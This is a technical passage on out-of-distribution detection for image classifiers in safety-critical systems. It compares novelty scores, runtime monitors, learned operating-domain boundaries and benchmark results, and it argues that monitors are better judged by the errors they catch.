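In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found the same sensitivity to style in photographs. They collected 31,807 images of new classes that resemble the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class dataset. The energy score separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.80. When they replaced the ImageNet-1K photographs with cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other renditions of known classes, the AUROC was 0.39, so the detector ranked a rendition of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new one about 61% of the time. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier was still 98% confident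 in the right answer, but the share of new-class images that another score, ViM, rated as less familiar than the ostrich fell from 99% to 62%.

Even so, engineers cannot simply rely on this sensitivity to flag changes of style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran the detectors on networks with random weights, for which no input is more familiar than any other. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones. So at least part of their response must come from general properties of images and networks, and it may not match the conditions the developers want to exclude.

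A single threshold cannot accept fog and flag foreign signs if both get the same scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that for practically any single score, there are different distributions of inputs that produce exactly the same distribution of scores. These need not include fog and foreign signs. In the paper's experiments, however, common detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. The paper's own method, which uses several measurements at once, could also tell the kinds apart. The kind of change affects how to respond to a flag, since foggy images may only need cleaning up, while a new class of sign calls for retraining.

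### Where the definitions blur

As fog thickens, it hides the sign as well as changing the image's style. In complete fog, every sign produces the same grey image. If 30 mph signs are the most common, at 40% of the signs on the road, the best possible guess is right 40% of the time. The shift still fits the definition of covariate shift, because *p*(*y* | *x*) for a grey image was always this uncertain, but the classifier cannot give a useful answer. Benchmarks can hide this problem because their makers often use software to add fog to a labelled photograph and keep the label, however thick the fog. Zhang and colleagues sample evenly from five levels of severity and count every resulting image as familiar.

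Heavy corruption also makes new classes harder to detect. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), the energy score on a small network had an AUROC of 0.85 on clean images and an average of 0.61 across 15 types of corruption at the highest severity. So a monitor that accepts images taken in thick fog may also miss the French sign in them.

A new subtype of a known class can be either semantic or covariate shift, depending on what the class label means. Suppose the British classifier was trained on the warning for wild animals, which shows a deer, and is then shown a Swedish sign with a moose. If its label means "deer sign", the moose sign is a semantic shift. If the label means "wild animals ahead", it is a covariate shift, and the classifier can output the right rule. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. The classifier may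 have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual animal.

For a safety monitor, the practical test is whether one of the component's outputs would lead to the right action. The moose sign passes this test because the driver should slow down in either case. Benchmarks involve no such action, so their makers have to decide which classes are new from the class names, and they have often decided badly. One popular benchmark treated "pastry dough" as a new class although "dough" was among the known ones. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 60% of another benchmark, a set of photographs of places, overlaps with ImageNet's classes.

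Detectors also do worst on subtypes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched for new classes among 2,597 ImageNet images that an earlier label check could not assign to any class. They confirmed 655 images of new classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Just over half were close relatives of the class in their original label. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best detector on a classifier trained with ImageNet's labels accepted 64% of these images, and no combination of model and detector accepted fewer than 51%. The sample is harder than average because every image in it had already misled a human labeller. The annotators also failed to agree on a class for 980 of the 2,597 images, so for many images even experts cannot say whether a detector should flag them.

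In some tasks, no input can fall outside the set of labels. DLR's landing-site network marks the people in a photograph, and "nobody" is a correct answer for any photograph without people. A scarecrow on the airfield is therefore not a new class by the usual definition, although developers would probably want the photograph flagged. Dario and colleagues avoid this problem by defining semantic shift more broadly, to include new attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between objects.

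Zhang and colleagues define out-of-distribution without a list of classes. Roughly, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its data falls where the reference distribution has almost none. Under this definition, a sentence unrelated to films is out-of-distribution for a program that rates how positive a film review is. Sketches of dogs would also be out-of-distribution for a collection of photographs, because it contains almost no pencil sketches, but Zhang and colleagues count such images as familiar in their full-spectrum tests.

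The difficulty is greatest for vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about images. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that category-based definitions fail for these models because their concepts have no fixed list and most developers do not release the training data. They propose to count an object as out-of-distribution if the model has probably not learned it well, either because it is incidental to the scene or because it has an unusual form. To find such objects, they used several image-text models to score how well an object's name fitted the picture, then had people check the anomalies. All ten models they tested did worse on the resulting questions. The benchmark is a useful test of robustness, but it mainly identifies objects that similar models recognise poorly, and such objects can still be common in the training data.

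### What a limit on parameters can express

Developers can turn some of these shifts into rules. For the sign classifier, the rules might be:

| Change | Possible limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of at least 200 m | Weather data or a visibility sensor |
| Dirt on the lens, sensor noise | Ranges for brightness, edges and similar properties | The image |
| Foreign signs | Position within Great Britain | Satellite positioning |
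| New traffic laws | Less than six months since the last legal review | The date |

A rule-based monitor cannot check a condition that has not been measured. The runway detector studied by Dario and colleagues has an operating domain with limits such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle of at most 10 degrees to either side. The domain also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset contained no weather information, so the team's rule-based monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. Adding fog, blur and noise to the test images did not change those values, so the rules could not detect the difference. To partly fill this gap, the team added a monitor of simple image properties, modelled on DLR's novelty detector.

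The position and date limits guard against foreign signs and new laws only indirectly. Most French signs are in France, but one at a British ferry port would pass the position check. The developers could write "only signs from the official British catalogue" into the ODD. That describes the domain exactly, but no sensor measures it, and a program that checked it would have to recognise signs the classifier has never learned. A novelty detector has to check conditions like this. The date limit stops the classifier if nobody has checked the law recently, but it does not detect a new law.

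## How a detector scores a single input

A neural network turns an input into an answer in stages. The sign classifier starts with the pixels of a photograph, computes several layers of internal values from them and ends with one number for each rule it has learned. A novelty detector can calculate its score at any of these stages, and the choice affects how much computation the detector needs and which kinds of novelty it misses. In many of the original papers, familiar inputs get higher scores, so some formulas below have the opposite sign from the published versions.

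### The input alone

The simplest way to score an image property, such as the brightness that DLR's novelty detector checks, is the z-score. It is the distance of a value *v* from the training average *μ* in units of the standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = |*v* − *μ*| / *σ*

Suppose the training photographs have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. A frame with a brightness of 75 then has a z-score of 3. If brightness follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, only about 0.3% of familiar frames score higher. Engineers often have no evidence that it does. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, suggest Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but guarantees only that at most 1/3², or about 11%, of familiar frames score 3 or higher.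 Developers can also fit a distribution to the training values and use −log *p*(*v*) as the score. This works better for a property with several common values, such as brightness in sunshine and under cloud.

These checks cost very little and do not depend on the network, but they would miss a French sign photographed in good light.

An autoencoder uses more of the image *x*, which it compresses into a short code and rebuilds as *g*(*x*). Developers train it on familiar images only and use the reconstruction error as the score:

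*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *g*(*x*)‖²

Ideally, the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar content badly because it never learned to compress such content. The method requires training and running a second network. The reconstruction error also depends on how complicated the image is. A uniform grey image may be easy to rebuild even if no training photograph looked like it, so the complete fog that hides every sign could get a low novelty score. Dario and colleagues note that some detectors look for unusual codes instead of large errors.

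### Why a likely image can still be unfamiliar

A density model learns an estimate of *p*(*x*), the probability density of the training images. A detector can use −log *p*(*x*) as a novelty score, since it is higher for inputs to which the model assigns lower density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this score in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it can fail completely.

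They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood it assigned to photographs of house numbers. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. They repeated the test on handwritten digits with a model trained on pictures of clothing.

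| Training images | New images from the same set | Images from another set |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical animal or vehicle. Two other kinds of density model failed in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

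Glow is a flow model, which means that it uses an invertible function *f* to turn an image into a vector with a simple, known distribution *p*_z. The density of the image is then:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The last term corrects for how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. House numbers scored slightly lower than the training images on the first term, as they should, but much higher on the correction. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, and it failed too. They trace this failure largely to the averages and variances of the pixel values. House numbers have similar averages to the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the distribution, where density is high.

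An input in the middle of a distribution can be unfamiliar, because the distribution may almost never produce anything like it. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest when every value is 0, which gives a uniform grey image. But nearly all images drawn from this distribution lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the grey image, where the density is lower by a factor of about *e*¹⁵³⁶.

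A more accurate density model would not necessarily improve detection. Li, Lu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Familiar values have mean 0, unfamiliar values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. An exact model of the familiar values gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A bad model that puts the mean of the familiar values far below zero gives 0.92, because it ranks larger values as more novel, and the unfamiliar values are usually larger. The best score depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar), and a model of the familiar data provides only the denominator.

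### Distances between internal values

Most detectors for image classifiers instead use the network's own internal values, usually those of the last layer before the output. These values form the feature vector, *h*(*x*), which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. During training, the network learns features that separate its classes, so two photographs of the same sign should have similar feature vectors even if their pixels differ.

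The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector is from the average while allowing for how much each feature normally varies. If *μ* is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the features' variances and how they vary together, the squared distance is:

*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

If two uncorrelated features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 3²/4 = 2.25 for the point (3, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). By ordinary distance, (3, 0) is farther from the mean. But a value of 3 is common for the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 2, while a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean for the second.

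Separate z-scores would also have caught that point, but they miss unusual combinations of features. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have z-scores of the same magnitude, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4.2 and 80. The second distance is much larger because one feature is high while the other is low.

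To build the detector, developers pass the training images through the network and calculate an average feature vector for each class, along with one covariance matrix for all classes. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class average. For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the averages and the matrix come to about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes. The original method, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), also alters the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, repeats this at every layer and combines the distances with learned weights.

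Newer versions of the Mahalanobis detector are simpler. Relative Mahalanobis distance takes the image's distance to each class and subtracts its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, so features that vary in the same way in every class affect the score less. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance.

All of these methods fail if the network has not learned the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. In larger networks, useful features often exist among many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set, AUROC rose by more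 than 10 points on average. The best directions for one unfamiliar set made the detector worse on others, so developers cannot choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

Correcting for variance can also make detection worse. On ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions equally, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. Detection improved at every step, even though the Gaussian model fitted the familiar data increasingly poorly.

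### Neighbours and boxes

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the *k*-th closest stored vector. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class. Using the *k*-th closest vector instead of the closest prevents a single unusual training image from making inputs near it score as familiar.

Nearest-neighbour scoring needs memory to store features of the training images. With ResNet-50 features, the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet would need about 10 gigabytes, unless the developers keep only a sample. In timing tests by Zhang and colleagues, nearest-neighbour scoring was among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer than a simple output score. They also warn that stored features may leak information about the training images. The method also depends on what the network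 has learned. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) cites earlier work in which the results of nearest-neighbour detection changed with how the network was trained.

Researchers in formal methods, who try to prove properties of software mathematically, developed box abstractions. The monitor records the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training data and widens this range by a small margin *δ*:

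[*m*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ] = [min *h*ᵢ − *δ*, max *h*ᵢ + *δ*]

The monitor stores the minimum and maximum value that each monitored neuron took on the training data, and flags an input if any neuron falls outside its range. It therefore accepts every training input, stores only two numbers per neuron and needs only simple comparisons. Engineers may also be able to prove that the later layers of the network cannot produce an unsafe output from any values within these ranges, even if the whole network is too large to verify. The monitor then checks during operation that the values are within the ranges, as Cheng and colleagues explain.

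A monitor can still raise false alarms on new images from the familiar distribution. If it takes its ranges from 10,000 images, a new image from the same distribution has at most a 2 in 10,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron. With 512 neurons and no margin added to the ranges, the expected number of violations per image is at most 512 × 2/10,001, or about 0.1, so up to about 10% of familiar images could raise an alarm. Some versions therefore tolerate a set number of violations.

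The empty corners of the box cause the opposite error. If each feature ranged from −3 to 3 in training, the point (2, −2) in the correlated example lies inside the box, although no training image came near that combination. One remedy is to sort the training vectors into clusters and draw a smaller box around each. Another is to record which neurons are on and off for each training image, and flag an input whose pattern differs from every recorded one in more than a few positions. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) turns the box idea into a score and compares it with 22 other methods, so box methods can now be compared with distance-based methods on the same benchmarks.

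### The network's outputs

A classifier's final layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits *f*₁, …, *f*_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The oldest and simplest score in this family is one minus the largest of these probabilities, on the assumption that the network will be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. It requires almost no extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities.

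But networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability above 0.95. The researchers separated digits from clothing better by dividing all logits by 3 before applying softmax. This step, called temperature scaling, makes the probabilities less extreme.

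Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logits directly, through a quantity called energy:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Higher energy means less familiar. Two sets of logits for a classifier with three classes show how it differs from softmax confidence:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | −10.00 |
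| (3, −7, −7) | 0.9999 | −3.00 |

Subtracting 7 from every logit raises the energy by exactly 7 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number with almost equal softmax confidence, 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, switching from softmax confidence to energy reduced the average FPR95 across six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. On pictures of textures, however, the switch reduced FPR95 only from 59% to 53% and worsened AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852.

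Energy works when networks produce larger logits for familiar inputs, which they often do, but training does not guarantee it. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for both rows of the table and does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that energy tracks the density of the training data because training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. The results for density models also show that tracking density would not be enough for reliable detection.

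Every score in this family measures how the network divides inputs among its known classes. Some familiar images are hard to classify, such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that output scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and the scores detected those textures at close to chance level.

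Several later methods change the internal values before computing an energy-like score. ReAct caps unusually large values, and ASH removes most of the small ones. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Combining sources of information does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence, the sum detected textures better for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other datasets.

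### Training with examples of novelty

If developers have some unfamiliar images, they can train the classifier to be uncertain about them. In outlier exposure, the training loss has two parts:

*L* = average loss on familiar images + *α* × average loss on outliers

The classifier is trained to predict the correct class for familiar images and to give every class equal probability for outliers, which is 10% each when there are ten classes. The weight *α* sets how much the outlier term counts in the training loss. Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to keep the energy of familiar images below one limit and the energy of outliers above another.

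Average FPR95 on the six unfamiliar sets fell to 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with energy training. The outliers were a very broad collection of small web images, the same collection that CIFAR-10 came from, so they probably covered much of the visual variety in the test sets.

Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure more strictly, with no class shared between the training outliers and the test data. An earlier version of their benchmark had shared classes, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, outlier exposure raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883 on similar new classes. On very different images it raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.814, while G-ODIN, which uses no outliers, reached 0.857. On a larger set of 200 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure slightly improved detection of similar classes and slightly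 worsened detection of very different images. The training outliers resembled one of the test sets of similar classes, which explains much of the difference. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that its method, which does not rely on outliers, also beat every outlier-exposure method it compared on very different images for two of three datasets.

How well an explicit "something else" class works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It assigned bottles and cans to "something else", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Similarly, using ordinary photographs as outlier examples did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits.

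Outlier training can also reduce the network's tolerance of harmless changes. In the same paper, it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on images of known classes that differed in style or quality from the training images. The sign classifier could similarly perform worse in the fog that developers had hoped it would handle.

Vision-language models make it possible to describe outliers in words instead of collecting images. Such a model can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. A detector compares the image with the names of the known classes and with a list of "negative" labels, and flags it if too much of the total similarity falls on the negative labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists on their images of new classes, many of them close relatives of known ones, and averaged the results over eight models:

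| Negative labels | Unfamiliar images accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| General dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar classes | 13.8% |

The method in the last row requires developers to know in advance what will appear, so it is not a usable detector. But its results show that the models' features contained enough information to recognise most of these images as new, and that the other lists lacked the right names. The makers of the sign classifier could get most of this benefit for French signs by adding the French catalogue to the list, but signs that nobody thought to include would remain difficult.

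### Learning a domain boundary from recorded data

Distance to known examples can also define an operating domain when experts cannot write down all its limits. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a paper from DLR, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) construct an ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each record lists measurements such as altitude and speed. The records show which combinations of values have occurred, whereas an expert's table of ranges would typically allow every combination of permitted values.

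The method places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around each recorded point *x*ᵢ:

*α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ))

The exponent contains a squared Mahalanobis distance, this time from a single record and with a matrix Σᵢ that sets the kernel's width. The value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 farther away. The method then combines all the kernels into one "affinity":

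*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*))

A condition belongs to the domain if its affinity *α*(*x*) is at or above a threshold, so 1 − *α*(*x*) serves as a novelty score. Suppose a drone has records at altitudes of 30 and 40 metres and each kernel has a width of 5 metres. At 35 metres, each kernel contributes 0.61, and the affinity is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. The affinity is 0.61 at 45 metres and about 0.01 at 55 metres. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain would include 35 and 45 metres but exclude 55 metres.

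To set the kernel widths, the method finds the typical gap between neighbouring records and allows kernels up to √(ln *N*) times as wide, which is about 3.7 gaps for 622,110 records. Isolated records get narrower kernels, so a single unusual flight adds little to the domain. If the developers also have conditions that they know lie outside the domain, the method checks the affinity there and, where it is too high, repeatedly narrows the kernel that contributes most.

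Christensen and colleagues tested this on simulated states from the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the correct domain. They set the threshold to exclude about 10% of held-out records. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. However, the method accepted only 59% of the conditions inside that domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, mainly because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. This caution is probably right for a safety monitor, but the operator would lose much of the system's intended use until more data arrived.

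A common alternative is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. In one test, the team removed a region from the vertical system's domain, and the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points there. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.6% after the team supplied examples from the removed region. On artificial two-dimensional domains, the kernel method ranked points only about as well as the best standard statistical methods for enclosing data.

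The method is attractive mainly for certification, because the same records always produce the same boundary, whatever their order and, with suitable scaling, whatever their units. The team left out neural detectors because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD. However, each check compares the new condition with every record, and the method can perform poorly when a few records have to cover many parameters. On an artificial domain with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the standard settings produced a region that overlapped the true one by less than 3%.

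The boundary also shows only where data exist, so an unsafe condition in the records stays inside the domain unless someone labels it as unsafe.

### Current results on image benchmarks

OpenOOD, a set of benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues, divides novel images into near and far novelty by whether they resemble the familiar images. For CIFAR-10, near novelty consists of photographs of other kinds of object, and far novelty includes digits and textures. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide this way, so OpenOOD puts the datasets on which detectors performed worse in the near group. The table gives AUROC for selected scores on ordinary trained classifiers, with the best in each column in bold.

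| Score | Source | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Outputs | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | Outputs | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | **0.906** | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
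| ViM | Features and outputs | 0.887 | **0.935** | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | Altered features, then energy | 0.753 | 0.785 | **0.782** | **0.957** |

No family of detectors is best on every benchmark. ASH is best on ImageNet but worst on CIFAR-10. For near novelty, nearest neighbours are best on CIFAR-10 but below plain softmax confidence on ImageNet. Energy improves on softmax confidence only for far novelty. Results also depend on the classifier's design. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with transformers, a newer type of network, ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage, while relative Mahalanobis distance worked better. OpenOOD leaves out density models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as generally less competitive and not yet proven on datasets the size of ImageNet.

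Changing how the classifier is trained can help as much as changing the score. Training ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes and distorts the training images, raised the near-OOD result for ASH from 0.782 to 0.822. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines a classifier with a vision-language model, outperformed most of the leading OpenOOD methods, but SCALE and CombOOD did better on ImageNet.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide more recent figures, from September 2026, for a much stronger classifier called EVA-02. They tried 21 detectors on each set of unfamiliar images and reported the best one. A selection of their results:

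| Unfamiliar images | Best detector | Accepted (FPR95) | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | ViM | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O, a varied collection | Mahalanobis++ | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO, new classes checked by hand | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard, new classes similar to known ones | ViM | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, new classes once mislabelled as known ones | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% | 0.842 |

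NINCO and SSB-hard are OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet, on which the best score with an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.782. EVA-02's large improvement comes mostly from better features, but part of it may be misleading because the network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before its final training on the 1,000 classes. SSB-hard takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so EVA-02's features had already been trained on the classes that the test treats as new.

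Distances between features do well in these newer tests. Across the 15 sets of unfamiliar images, a score based on features had the lowest FPR95 on 11, a combination of features and outputs on three, and energy after ReAct on one. None of the five scores that use only the logits was best on any set. No single detector was best on every set, and the figures overstate how well they would all perform in use, because a developer has to choose a detector before knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

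Many detectors also have settings, such as the number of neighbours *k* or the share of values that ASH removes. OpenOOD chooses them with a separate set of unfamiliar images, whereas some earlier papers used the test images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the search for every benchmark, because researchers developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs. A team that wants to monitor aerial images or road signs would also have to tune the settings again, using unfamiliar images from its own domain.

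## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

A benchmark like OpenOOD measures how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, but safety engineers want to stop wrong outputs. Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else, would not do exactly that:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts an error |
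| Unfamiliar input | Rejects a correct answer | Rejects an error |

Suppose a person detector processes 10,000 photographs. It gets 1% of the 9,500 familiar ones wrong, or 95, and 30% of the 500 from untested conditions wrong, or 150. A perfect novelty detector rejects all 500 unfamiliar photographs, which stops 150 errors but also discards 350 correct outputs. It lets through the 95 errors on familiar photographs. Dario and colleagues express such counts as shares of all inputs. Here the safety gain (errors caught) is 1.5%, the residual hazard (errors missed) is 0.95%, and the availability cost (correct outputs rejected) is 3.5%.

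If the unfamiliar inputs all belong to new classes, the network cannot classify any of them correctly, so a perfect detector discards no correct answers. But the detector still misses every error the network makes on familiar inputs.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should evaluate monitors on errors directly. If *f*(*x*) is the model's output and Ω(*x*) the correct answer, the model scope described earlier is the set

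*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the network's output for it is wrong, and an ideal monitor flags exactly those inputs. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining can change it even if the training distribution stays the same. OMS detection does not need new algorithms. Developers can use the same energy score or Mahalanobis distance as in out-of-distribution detection, but they evaluate how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones instead of familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

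OMS labels are also easier to define. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in this sequence marks where the images become unfamiliar. If an evaluator draws the line before the first step, a perfect novelty detector rejects about four correct answers at that step for every error it stops. OMS labels are sometimes unclear too, since it is hard to say whether a badly overexposed image of a dog should still count as a dog.

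In their main experiment, the team paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases.

The team first simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known origin of each image. In the 18 cases with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

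Such figures depend heavily on the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and every image from new classes. If new classes make up half of the test images, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of all errors. If they make up 1%, as they might in service, it catches only 17%, because most errors come from familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: softmax confidence and energy, each with and without ReAct, plus Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor. The results depended on whether the labels marked errors or unfamiliar images. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in catching unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. The experiment does not show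 how the monitors would perform with realistic thresholds, because the team gave each score the threshold that best balanced missed detections and false alarms.

The same paper describes a simple improvement. One of its classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Such images often have unusual features, so a box that contains them is much larger than one around only the correctly classified images. When the team left out the misclassified images, the box monitor's average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its flags that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work. Leaving out the 127 images would make no sense for a pure novelty detector, because training images are familiar by definition.

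Novelty and error are still related. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) modelled the distribution of a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. The paper used this to detect mistakes on ordinary test inputs as well as to detect unfamiliar inputs. A novelty score can therefore help catch errors on familiar inputs, but measuring how much it helps requires data on actual errors.

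### Scores that measure something other than novelty

The criticism so far would apply even to a perfect novelty detector. Li and colleagues argue that common detectors are far from perfect because their scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual for the network, and an output score measures whether the network is undecided between its known classes.

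A classifier's training rewards only features that help separate the known classes, so the network may lose the information that marks an unknown class. The classifier described earlier that could not separate dogs from cats is an example.

To see how much information larger networks lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of an unfamiliar set. Because a real detector has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar set, they treat this classifier's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and they call the shortfall from 1 "irreducible" error. On ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes resemble ImageNet's, the shortfall was still over 5% for their largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data.

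A non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, and earlier layers of the network may contain information that the last layer has lost, so "irreducible" is too strong a word. The result also means that most pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images can be ranked correctly using the largest network's features. The best existing detector did considerably worse than the linear classifier, and choosing the right features closed much of the gap. Lost information is therefore the main problem for small networks with few classes. Large pre-trained networks keep more information, but choosing the right features in advance is still difficult.

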